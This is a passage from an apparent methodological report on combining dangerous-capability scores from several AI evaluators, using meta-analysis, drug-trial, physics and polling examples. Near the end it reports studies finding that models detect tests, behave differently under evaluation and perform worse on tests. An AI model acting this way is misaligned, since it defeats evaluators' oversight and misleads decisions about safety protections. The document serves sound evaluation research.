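| Each benchmark counts equally | −4.8 |
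| Each domain counts equally, as CAISI prefers | −7.7 |
| Each domain counts equally, without abstract reasoning | −5.3 |

(CAISI's actual calculation uses log-odds and older benchmarks as well, so these averages only show how sensitive the result is to the weights.)

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also trace the large gap to these three benchmarks. They object that CAISI used a simple scaffold instead of products such as Claude Code, which models are trained to work in. The criticism is fair, but better scaffolds would presumably help Opus 4.6 too, so it doesn't show that the true gap is smaller. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in true performance, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

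They also cite Epoch AI's capability index, on which open models have been roughly 3–7 months behind since early 2025. For Chinese models since 2023, Epoch AI gives an average lag of 7 months and a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's figure of 8 months is well within that range.

The choice and weighting of benchmarks seem to explain most of the disagreement, though contamination and CAISI's set-up may also contribute. No single number of months describes V4 Pro well. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, makes the general point that one figure doesn't show which capabilities a model has. V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but well behind on hacking, which matters most for a dangerous-capability estimate. But the evidence on hacking comes from a single benchmark that CAISI only partly ran.

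### Results that never appear

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it claimed the model's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no benchmark results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security (how well a model resists hidden instructions meant to hijack it). An analyst therefore can't estimate Z.ai's evaluator effect on hacking tests, and any combined estimate has to rely on other evaluators' results.

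An analyst who averages only the available results assumes that the missing ones would have been similar. It is safer to try a range of values for the missing results. Suppose three evaluators report that a model solves 38%, 44% and 50% of a set of attack tasks, and the developer reports nothing. The average is 44%. If the developer's result could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 60%, the average of all four would be between 38% and 48%. The missing result could change a decision that depends on whether the average is above 45%, but not one with a threshold of 30%.

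It is hard to guess which way a missing result would move the estimate. A missing mathematics score suggests a poor result, because developers like to advertise good ones. But a developer might hide a high hacking score to avoid restrictions or a low one to avoid looking weak, or it might never have run the test. Some results are missing for practical reasons, as when DeepSeek left entries blank for two rival models whose servers were too busy to respond.

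Estimating a missing result from a model's general ability is also risky. An analyst who did this for GLM-5.2 would have guessed too low, because the model was better at hacking than its overall ability suggested.

Evaluators can also leave comparison models unnamed. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American evaluation, while top American models that the institutes did not name averaged 76.2%. GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier tests. Kimi K3 is 44 points behind the unnamed models' average but less than 9 behind GPT-5.5, and readers can't judge which comparison is more relevant without the names.

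### Each evaluator's incentives

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks because those scores help sell models. Their incentives conflict on tests of dangerous capabilities. A high hacking score may attract security companies as customers, but it may also oblige the developer to add expensive protections or delay a release.

Governments may care how foreign models compare with domestic ones. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". A White House plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government, and it needs companies' cooperation to test closed models without their outer safeguards.

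These incentives don't show that CAISI's numbers are wrong. CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Joint work with the UK's institute provides some further protection against bias, although Britain is a close ally and a joint test is not an independent replication.

Independent testers depend on developers for early or unfiltered access, so they may worry that a developer will withhold its next model if they publish a harsh report. How much this affects published results is unknown. Testers may also need funding from developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, and has access to most of its problems. If that access raised OpenAI's scores, closed models would look further ahead of open models than they are.

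When developers also test each other's models, an analyst can measure whether evaluators treat their own models differently, which is better than lowering a score just because the evaluator had a motive to inflate it. Suppose that, on the same tests, a developer scores its own models 6 points higher than an independent tester does, but its rivals' models only 2 points higher. The analyst can treat the extra 4 points as an estimate of own-model bias and subtract them from the developer's scores for its own models only. The 4 points could have an innocent cause, such as a scaffold that the developer built around its own model. This calculation corrects only score bias, so the analyst still has to deal with test selection and missing results.

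### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better data on conflicts of interest. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

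Across all the drugs, a drug's measured advantage was 49% larger when its manufacturer sponsored the trial (0.52 standard deviations instead of 0.35). The chance that a drug was found the most effective in its trial was 67% with the manufacturer's sponsorship and 39% without it. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the sponsorship effect shrank, and publication bias explained most of it. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained little of it.

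A broader review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), reached a similar conclusion from 75 papers about drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment) and no worse on other standard checks of study quality, so a checklist of good methods would not have revealed the problem.

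The 49% figure shouldn't be applied to AI scores, because it measures one drug's advantage over another. But the finding that sponsored trials can be well run individually and still give a misleading picture as a group fits what little is known about AI developers. The developers' science scores were only about a point above Epoch AI's in the paired comparison, while the choice of benchmarks changed V4 Pro's apparent lag by months.

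### Why the usual statistical repairs need more data

Meta-analysts often use a funnel plot to look for missing studies. The plot shows each study's result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large, precise studies cluster near the true value at the top, while small ones scatter more widely below, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have shelved small studies with unfavourable results, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

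A handful of evaluators provides too few results to show a funnel shape. A common rule is not to test a funnel plot for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. AI evaluators also tend to use the same questions, so their results have similar precision and appear at about the same height on the plot. Even a lopsided plot might not mean that results are missing. An evaluator that pays for very long attempts can afford fewer of them, so its scores will be higher and less precise, which looks like publication bias.

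Selection models instead estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. In a simple version, evaluators publish every favourable result and a share w of the unfavourable ones. If the true effect is zero and each result has a standard error of 5 points, the published results will average

0.8 × 5 × (1 − w) / (1 + w)

With w at 0.25, that is 2.4 points too high, and 80% of the published results will be favourable.

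Suppose an analyst has five published results, and four are favourable. The selection model predicts this split with w at 0.25, but a true effect of 4.2 points with no selection would also produce it. With neither selection nor a true effect, at least four of five results would still be favourable 19% of the time. The analyst would need many more results to tell these explanations apart, so with few evaluators the correction depends largely on the starting assumption about w.

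### Committing to tests in advance

Preventing selection is easier than correcting for it. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before running them. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards, and smaller for registered trials than for unregistered ones. Other research norms changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause.

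An AI evaluator could do the same by publishing a dated plan before it gets access to a model. The plan would list the benchmarks and their weights, the scaffold, the token budgets, the scoring rules and the comparison models. The evaluator would also promise to report every listed test, including any that fail for technical reasons. If the plan is sensitive, the evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. It can later show the plan to a trusted outsider, who can recompute the code and confirm that nothing has changed.

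CAISI states that it committed to its overall suite before testing V4 Pro and did not select benchmarks by their results, but its report doesn't cite a dated public plan. The suite also changes between reports. Only four of the nine benchmarks for V4 Pro were among the eight that CAISI used for Kimi K2 Thinking a few months earlier. For GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench. Evaluators have good reason to replace benchmarks that have become too easy, but a public record would let outsiders check when and why they did so.

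An evaluation plan dated before testing can still be weighted against a particular model. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation had found that the company's models were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. An evaluator who knew this could design a suite on which the next DeepSeek model was likely to do badly, before seeing any of its results. There is no sign that CAISI did so, and hacking is an obvious choice for a government to test. Publishing separate results for each domain would let readers apply their own weights.

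## Combining the corrected results into one estimate

An analyst with several results for the same target quantity can average them. The method is easiest to learn on uncorrected results, so this example reuses the invented developer, tester and institute, which report success rates of 30%, 42% and 50% on the same attack tasks. This time each result has some chance error.

| Evaluator | Result | Standard error, in points | Share of the common-effect average | Share of the random-effects average |
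|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | 3 | 52% | 35% |
| Tester | 42% | 5 | 19% | 31% |
| Institute | 50% | 4 | 29% | 33% |

### The common-effect average

The simplest method assumes that all three evaluators measure the same success rate and differ only by chance. Each result gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, here 1/9, 1/25 and 1/16:

average = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

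standard error = 1 / √(sum of weights)

The average is 38.1%, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval of 34% to 42%. The developer's result gets more than half the weight simply because its test has the least chance error.

We can check the assumption by dividing each result's distance from the average by that result's standard error, squaring the answers and adding them up. The total, called Q, is 16.7. If the results differed only by chance, Q would average 2 (one less than the number of results) and would reach 16.7 about once in 4,000 times.

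Even so, the analyst shouldn't use Q to choose a method. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, says never to base the choice on such a test. Many statisticians base it on whether identical underlying results are plausible. Identical results aren't plausible for evaluators with different scaffolds and token budgets, whatever the value of Q.

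### The random-effects average

The random-effects method assumes that each evaluator's set-up has its own underlying success rate, and that these rates scatter around a mean with standard deviation τ. The between-evaluator variance is τ². An old and simple formula estimates it from the amount by which Q exceeds its chance value:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁)

Here k is the number of results, S₁ is the sum of the common-effect weights, and S₂ is the sum of their squares. In the example, τ² is 14.7/0.130, or 113, so τ is about 10.6 points.

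The analyst then adds 113 to each squared standard error and recalculates the weights, which are now nearly equal. The average becomes 40.4%, with a standard error of 6.6 points and an interval of 27.5% to 53.3%. More questions would hardly narrow the interval, because with a spread of 10.6 points between the three evaluators, the standard error would still be 6.1 points if each of them asked a million questions.

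This interval treats τ as known, although three results are too few to estimate it precisely. A standard method gives a 95% interval for τ of roughly 4 to 63 points, and the upper end is impossible for percentages. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment allows for this uncertainty. It rescales the standard error, here from 6.6 to 5.9 points, according to how widely the results scatter. It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from Student's t-distribution, which is 4.30 for three results. The interval widens to 15% to 66%.

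That interval may well be too wide. Deeks and colleagues say that Hartung–Knapp intervals are often too wide with two or three studies, while the simple interval is probably too narrow, and they advise reporting both. Medical reviewers often face this problem. *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* (Veroniki and McKenzie, 2024) cites a finding that 75% of the meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews contain five or fewer studies. A Bayesian analysis can help by starting from a prior for τ, and medicine has libraries of such priors drawn from thousands of earlier meta-analyses. AI evaluation seems to have nothing comparable, so for now the prior would be largely a guess.

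### Predicting a new evaluator, and why to use log-odds

None of these intervals shows what a fourth evaluator would find. That takes a prediction interval, which includes the spread between evaluators as well as the uncertainty in their mean:

average ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

With the same multiplier of 4.30, the interval runs from −13% to 94%. A negative success rate is impossible, which is a good reason to do the calculation in log-odds and convert the answer back. The average is then 40.2%, the Hartung–Knapp interval is 19% to 66%, and the prediction interval is 7% to 86%. (It covers the new evaluator's underlying rate. Its reported score would vary slightly more, because of chance in its own test.)

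The scale matters most near 0% and 100%. Suppose three evaluators each ask 200 questions, and a model answers 2, 6 and 16 of them correctly. The Hartung–Knapp interval is −5% to 12% when calculated in percentages, and 0.3% to 32% when calculated in log-odds. The second interval is wide, but it contains no impossible values. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review of how often patients report breathlessness, used log-odds because most of its proportions were below 20% or above 80%. The conversion fails if a model passes everything or nothing, because the log-odds are then infinite. This happened when GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. In that case, the analyst should fit a statistical model directly to the counts of successes and failures.

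The methods give very different intervals because they answer different questions.

| Method | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 34–42% | What is the success rate, if all three evaluators measure the same one? |
| Random-effects | 28–53% | What would similar evaluators find on average, if we knew how much they vary? |
| Hartung–Knapp | 15–66% | What would they find on average, given that we don't know how much they vary? |
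| Prediction, in log-odds | 7–86% | What would one more similar evaluator find? |

Estimating how capable the model is requires a further assumption. Deeks and colleagues point out that a random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases are as likely to be positive as negative, which they consider unlikely.

The prediction interval is also unreliable when there are few studies. Deeks and colleagues encourage its use with about five or more and warn that with fewer it can be far too wide or too narrow. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes an older version of the formula, which uses a multiplier of 12.7 for three results and would give an interval from 0.1% to 99.8%.

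### I-squared and its misuse

Many meta-analyses summarise disagreement with a statistic called I-squared:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example, I-squared is 14.7/16.7, or 88%. It estimates the share of the variation in the results that is due to something other than chance. A high value doesn't mean that the evaluators disagree by a lot, though people often read it that way. Suppose three evaluators each ask 10,000 questions and report 40%, 42% and 44%. I-squared is 94%, higher than in the first example, even though the results are within 4 points of each other. Chance variation is so small in tests this large that real differences of a few points account for nearly all of the variation. *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) showed the same thing by simulating ever larger trials. I-squared rose to nearly 100% while the actual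 spread between trials stayed the same on average.

Higgins helped introduce I-squared in 2002. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins and López-López (2025) warn against the popular rule that 25% is low, 50% moderate and 75% high, which was a tentative suggestion for randomised trials. An AI model's success rate is more like the prevalence of a disease than the result of a randomised trial, since success rates and prevalence are both single proportions with no control group. The median I-squared in 134 meta-analyses of prevalence was 96.9%. A high I-squared is therefore not by itself a reason to refuse to combine evaluators' results.

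The useful number is τ, because it measures how far apart evaluators typically are in percentage points (or log-odds). According to *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, only about 26% of meta-analyses report it in any form.

### Correcting before combining

Now suppose the three evaluators' effects, estimated from other models they all tested, are −8, +2 and +6 points, each with a standard error of 4 points. The analyst subtracts each evaluator's effect from its result and adds the squared standard errors of the two.

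| Evaluator | Reported | Effect | Corrected | New standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | −8 | 38% | √(3² + 4²) = 5.0 |
| Tester | 42% | +2 | 40% | √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 |
| Institute | 50% | +6 | 44% | √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 |

Q falls to 0.6, less than chance alone would usually produce, so the estimate of τ is zero and the common-effect and random-effects averages are equal. The combined estimate is 40.5%, almost the same as before, but the simple interval is now half as wide, from 34% to 47%.

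The estimate did not change because the analyst chose a reference that makes the three effects add up to zero. If the analyst had used the institute as the reference instead, the effects would be −14, −4 and 0. With the same uncertainties, the combined estimate would be 46.5%, with an interval of 40% to 53%. Both intervals have the same width because neither accounts for uncertainty about the reference.

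The calculation also assumes that the errors in the three corrections are independent. They may well not be, because all three corrections come from the same few models. If those models were unusual, every correction could be off in the same direction.

| Correlation between the errors in the corrections | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 36–45% |
| 0 | 34–47% |
| 0.5 | 33–48% |
| 1 | 31–49% |

The first row is misleading. Forcing the three effects to average zero makes their errors cancel out, which produces a negative correlation and the narrowest interval. But it also rules out, by definition, the possibility that all the evaluators score too low.

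The analyst also should not estimate the evaluator effects from the results for the model under study. If the effects were calculated from the 30%, 42% and 50% results themselves, the corrected results would agree perfectly, but that agreement would not be evidence that the correction was accurate.

The corrected results are compatible with any τ from 0 to about 18 points, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that the evaluators now agree, even with effects from other models. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) gives a real example from three studies of a gene variant in children with arthritis, where the estimate of τ was zero but the data were also compatible with an I-squared of 90%. The ordinary Hartung–Knapp adjustment can fail here because it shrinks the standard error when results happen to agree closely. Röver and colleagues recommend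 a modified version that never shrinks it, which gives an interval of 27% to 54% for the corrected results.

### When experts have to judge the bias

Often there won't be enough shared models to estimate the effects. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a way to use expert judgement instead. They tested it on eight studies of a routine injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, which stops them from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and doses and outcomes differed. The method has five steps:

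1. Define the target question.
2. Write a short protocol for an idealised version of each study, the one its researchers would have run if nothing had gone wrong.
3. List the internal biases by comparing the actual study with the idealised one.
4. List the external biases by comparing the idealised study with the target question.
5. Ask several assessors, working separately, to mark a range for each bias that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as not.

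The middle of each range is the expected bias, and half its width is roughly one standard deviation. Suppose an assessor thinks the developer's small token budget lowered its score by between 4 and 12 points. If the target is maximum performance, this is an external bias of −8 points with a standard deviation of 4, which is the correction in the table above. A broken test environment would be an internal bias. An assessor who expects several independent biases adds their means and adds their variances. Turner and colleagues treat some biases as proportional instead, which would suit a grader that misses a fifth of all successes.

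In the unadjusted random-effects average of the pregnancy studies, the odds of forming antibodies with the injection were 0.28 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, the ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The adjustment hardly changed the estimate but almost tripled its variance. It also reduced the estimated spread between studies to zero, partly because the studies' results moved closer together and partly because each became less certain.

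Analysts more often give a weak study less weight or leave it out. The next table applies each approach to the developer's result alone, keeps the other two results as reported, and uses a random-effects average.

| Treatment of the developer's 30% | Combined estimate | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as reported | 40.4% | 28–53% |
| Double its standard error | 41.4% | 30–52% |
| Add 8 points, with 4 points of uncertainty | 43.8% | 37–51% |
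| Leave it out | 46.6% | 39–54% |

Doubling the standard error has little effect on the weights, which already depend mostly on the spread between evaluators. It also ignores what the analyst knows about the direction of the error. Leaving the result out has a larger effect, but it discards a test that was informative about everything except the budget. Exclusion is an extreme form of bias adjustment. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which applied Turner and colleagues' method to studies of diet and body fat, notes that an assessor who considers a study irrelevant can mark a very wide range, which gives the study practically no weight.

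One objection is that the biases are matters of opinion, so an analyst could pick assessors who will give the desired answer. Turner and colleagues reply that excluding some studies and treating the rest as perfect involves even stronger judgements, which nobody has to write down. Analysts can't use I-squared or τ to determine which biases are real either. The four assessors in Turner and colleagues' paper reached similar answers (0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31), which is somewhat reassuring, but they were also the paper's authors, and people who share a background can make the same mistake. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, a later study, found that assessors were considerably more consistent when they first saw data on how large such biases had been in other trials. For AI evaluators, the experiments on budgets, scaffolds and graders could supply such data.

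Turner and colleagues also treat biases in different studies as independent, which they say probably makes their intervals too narrow. The problem is likely to be worse for AI evaluators, because they often use the same benchmarks and software. The workload is at least manageable, since each study took an assessor about two hours, plus three hours for one person to complete the checklist.

### How physicists combine laboratories that disagree

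Measurement scientists face the same problem with Newton's gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. In *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) combined 16 measurements of G whose spread was 4.2 times the typical stated error. They call the part of the spread that the stated errors don't explain "dark uncertainty", because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

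One remedy is to multiply every laboratory's stated error by the same factor. CODATA, the body that recommends values for physical constants, does this for G. Its factor is 3.9, which is needed to bring every result within twice its enlarged error of the average. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) keeps that factor for the 2022 values. The other remedy is to add the same extra variance to every result, as a random-effects average does.

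| Method | G, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stated errors by 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Add a common variance | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Add different variances to different groups of results | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |

Multiplying every stated error by the same factor leaves the relative weights unchanged, so laboratories that state small errors still dominate the average. Merkatas and colleagues found that four of the 16 results contributed almost nothing. In the invented AI example, a standard version of this method multiplies the errors by 2.9. The average stays at 38.1%, and the interval becomes 26% to 50%.

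Adding a variance seems the better choice for AI evaluators, because their stated errors mostly reflect how many questions they asked rather than how good their set-ups were. Merkatas and colleagues' own method, in the table's last row, adds less variance to results near the consensus and more to outlying ones. This is attractive, but with only three evaluators it is too hard to tell which one is the outlier.

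Dark uncertainty still leaves out errors that the laboratories share, so *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a study of measurements in chip manufacturing, treats it as only a lower bound on the uncertainty the laboratories have missed. The same applies to τ.

Physicists also look for the cause of a disagreement. Several of the 16 values of G have changed since publication because someone found a mistake. One team, for example, had applied the same correction twice. The international measurement bureau BIPM produced the two highest values, and NIST has since repeated the measurement with BIPM's own apparatus, according to the references in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026). An AI evaluator could run a rival's scaffold before anyone averages the two scores.

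### A template for reporting the estimate

Readers need enough detail to redo the calculation with different choices. The template below draws on the items Veroniki and McKenzie list for medical reviews and adds some for AI evaluators. It is filled in for the invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Maximum performance on a named set of attack tasks |
| Results included | Developer 30% ± 3, tester 42% ± 5, institute 50% ± 4 |
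| Results missing or left out | None known |
| Corrections and their source | −8, +2 and +6 points, each ± 4, from other models that all three tested |
| Reference | Evaluator effects average zero |
| Method and scale | Random-effects average, in percentage points |
| Combined estimate | 40.5%, with a simple interval of 34–47% |
| Spread between evaluators (τ) | 10.6 points before correction, 0 after (95% interval 0 to 18) |
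| Prediction for a new evaluator, uncorrected | 7–86% |
| Errors that all the evaluators may share | Not included in any interval |

If the analyst knows of unpublished results, the report should also give the estimate under a plausible range of values for them.

A second table should show what happens when the analyst changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
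| Main analysis | 40.5% | 34–47% |
| Log-odds instead of percentage points | 40.5% | 34–47% |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp interval | 40.5% | 27–54% |
| Errors in the corrections fully shared | 40.1% | 31–49% |
| No corrections, simple interval | 40.4% | 28–53% |
| No corrections, Hartung–Knapp interval | 40.4% | 15–66% |
| Developer's result left out | 42.2% | 34–51% |
| Institute as the reference | 46.5% | 40–53% |

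If the developer's policy requires extra protections at 45%, only the estimate in the last row is above the threshold. But every interval in the table includes 45%, so the analyst can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

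## Checking whether the combined estimate beats the best single evaluator

A combined estimate usually beats the best single evaluator when the evaluators are about equally accurate and mostly make different mistakes. It usually does worse when one evaluator is much more accurate than the others, or when they all err in the same direction and one errs less. An analyst rarely knows in advance which situation applies, so finding out takes both some arithmetic and checks against new results.

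### How shared error limits averaging

Suppose every evaluator's result has the same typical error, σ, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ. Error here means the whole distance from the true capability, not only chance. We can split each error into a part that all the evaluators share, with variance ρσ², and a part of the evaluator's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k results leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by k:

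variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 8 points and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging four evaluators lowers the typical error from 8 points to 6.3. Adding more evaluators cannot lower it below 5.7.

| Number of evaluators | Typical error if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
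| 4 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives that number as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k sources whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation ρ. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and twelve with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1. An analyst who treated those twelve as independent would report an error of 2.3 points when the actual error was 7.6.

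We can't estimate ρ from the evaluators' results, because the spread of the results depends only on the errors the evaluators don't share. A typical spread of 5.7 points could come from independent errors of 5.7 points, errors of 8 points with a correlation of 0.5, or errors of 18 points with a correlation of 0.9. Close agreement between evaluators is therefore weak evidence that their results are accurate.

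### When the best evaluator wins

Even when evaluators' errors are independent, an equal average can be less accurate than the best single evaluator. Suppose one evaluator has a typical error of 4 points and two others have typical errors of 12. The equal average has a typical error of √(4² + 12² + 12²)/3, or 5.8 points. Weighting each result by one over the square of its typical error gives the best evaluator 82% of the weight and lowers the combined error to 3.6 points.

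That is only slightly better than 4 points, and the analyst has to know each evaluator's error to achieve it. If the analyst mistakes a weak evaluator for the strong one and gives it the 82% weight, the combined estimate's error rises to 9.9 points.

For two evaluators with independent errors, the equal average beats the better one as long as the other's error is less than 1.7 times as large. With a correlation of 0.5 the limit falls to 1.3 times, and with 0.9 it falls to 1.05. Using the ideal weights instead doesn't always help. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the ideal weight for the weaker source is negative if the correlation is higher than the smaller error divided by the larger. For errors of 4 and 12 points, that happens at any correlation above one third. Few analysts would want to defend a negative weight, so in these cases they should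 use the better evaluator alone.

Forecasters have found that simple averages are hard to beat with more refined weights, according to a review of 50 years of research by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*. Part of the reason is that estimating the weights adds error of its own. If the error in the weight is independent of the results, Claeskens and colleagues show that for two sources it adds

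variance of the weight × variance of the gap between the two results

If two independent evaluators have errors of 6 and 8 points, their equal average has an error of 5.0, and the ideal weights, 64% and 36%, lower it to 4.8. But if the analyst's estimate of the 64% is typically off by 20 percentage points, the error rises to 5.2, which is worse than the equal average. Unequal weights are worth using only when there is strong evidence that some evaluators are much more accurate than others.

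The best evaluator is also hard to identify in advance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Kohli then compared their majority vote with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

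The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three datasets, but Kohli could identify it only by looking at the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on the second dataset, with 84.2% correct against the panel's 77.7%. On the first dataset it got only 68.3%, while the panel got 72.0%. Someone who had chosen it on the strength of the second dataset would have done worse than the panel on the first. (These were ordinary language tasks, so the correlation may be quite different for organisations that test dangerous capabilities.)

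The Australian polls had the same problem. Jackman needed the election result to find out that Galaxy was more accurate than the average of the five firms.

### How much error pollsters share

American elections provide enough results to measure polls' shared error directly. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when voters were less likely to change their minds.

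The typical polling error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of polls in Senate races and 88% in presidential races. Polls for the same election also shared a bias, which averaged about 2 points in one direction or the other.

These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. If the shared biases follow a bell curve, an average size of 2 points corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 points. The shared part then accounts for 2.5²/3.5² of the variance, so ρ is about 0.5. Averaging the roughly seven polls per election would lower the typical error from 3.5 points to 2.7, and averaging hundreds would lower it only to 2.5.

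The polls' shared error changed direction from one election to another, so nobody could have removed it by subtracting a fixed amount. But when polls overstated one party's support in a state's race for governor, they tended to overstate it in the state's Senate race too. AI evaluators that underestimate a model's hacking ability might also underestimate its ability in biology, but nobody seems to have measured this.

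The poll study doesn't justify doubling every stated margin. In *Survey Statistics*, an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that the stated margin changes with sample size but bias doesn't. One of the study's authors agreed that the factor of two is not a general rule. Another reader described a later study of 6,375 Senate polls, which found that errors have become smaller but more uniform. If polls increasingly err together, individual polls can improve while averaging them helps less.

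### Where AI evaluators' errors may overlap

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar methods to predict who will vote. AI evaluators also share methods. Many use the same open-source software, so a poor default prompt or a bug in a standard scaffold can affect them all. Many also use public tasks. If those tasks were in a model's training data, every evaluator's score will be too high.

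Limited access usually leads evaluators to underestimate a model's abilities. Outside evaluators who all test the same restricted version may all miss an ability that further training would bring out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading developers also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they release, and outsiders may not be able to test these.

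Models that recognise tests are a newer source of shared error. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that all 12 models it studied could tell tests from real use much better than chance, and that the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were better at it than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models are close behind American ones. In experiments, models have also performed worse on tests than in other settings.

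It is still unclear how much this changes results, or in which direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied handled safety-related decisions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test was for made a significant difference, but telling it that it was in a test did not. These results concern how models choose to behave, so they can't be used to correct a hacking score.

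Comparing evaluators won't reveal that a model recognises their tests if it recognises all of them and reacts to each in the same way. If it recognises only the less realistic tests, the evaluators' scores will differ, and part of the difference will look like an ordinary evaluator effect.

Because shared error limits how much averaging helps, adding an evaluator that works differently can improve the combined estimate more than its accuracy suggests. For example, the average of the four evaluators with errors of 8 points and a correlation of 0.5 has an error of 6.3 points. Adding a fifth evaluator of the same kind lowers that only to 6.2. Adding instead a less accurate evaluator, with an error of 10 points that is independent of the others', lowers it to 5.3 if the analyst gives it 29% of the weight. An evaluator that wrote its own tasks and built its own scaffold would be a good candidate.

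### Should a safety decision follow the average or the highest result?

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so the most accurate estimate isn't always the best basis for a decision. Suppose a developer must add protections if a model can solve at least 45% of a set of attack tasks. Adding protections needlessly causes a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a dangerous model unprotected causes a loss of 9. If p is the probability that the model meets the threshold, the expected loss is 9p without protections and 1 − p with them. Adding protections therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 10%.

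The corrected results of the hypothetical developer, tester and institute gave a combined estimate of 40.5%, with a standard error of 3.2 points that did not include shared error. The table shows the effect of adding a shared error of 5 points, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that the analyst had no strong view beforehand.

| | Chance that the model is over 45% | Average cost without protections | Average cost with protections |
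|---|---|---|---|
| Without shared error | 8% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| With shared error | 22% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

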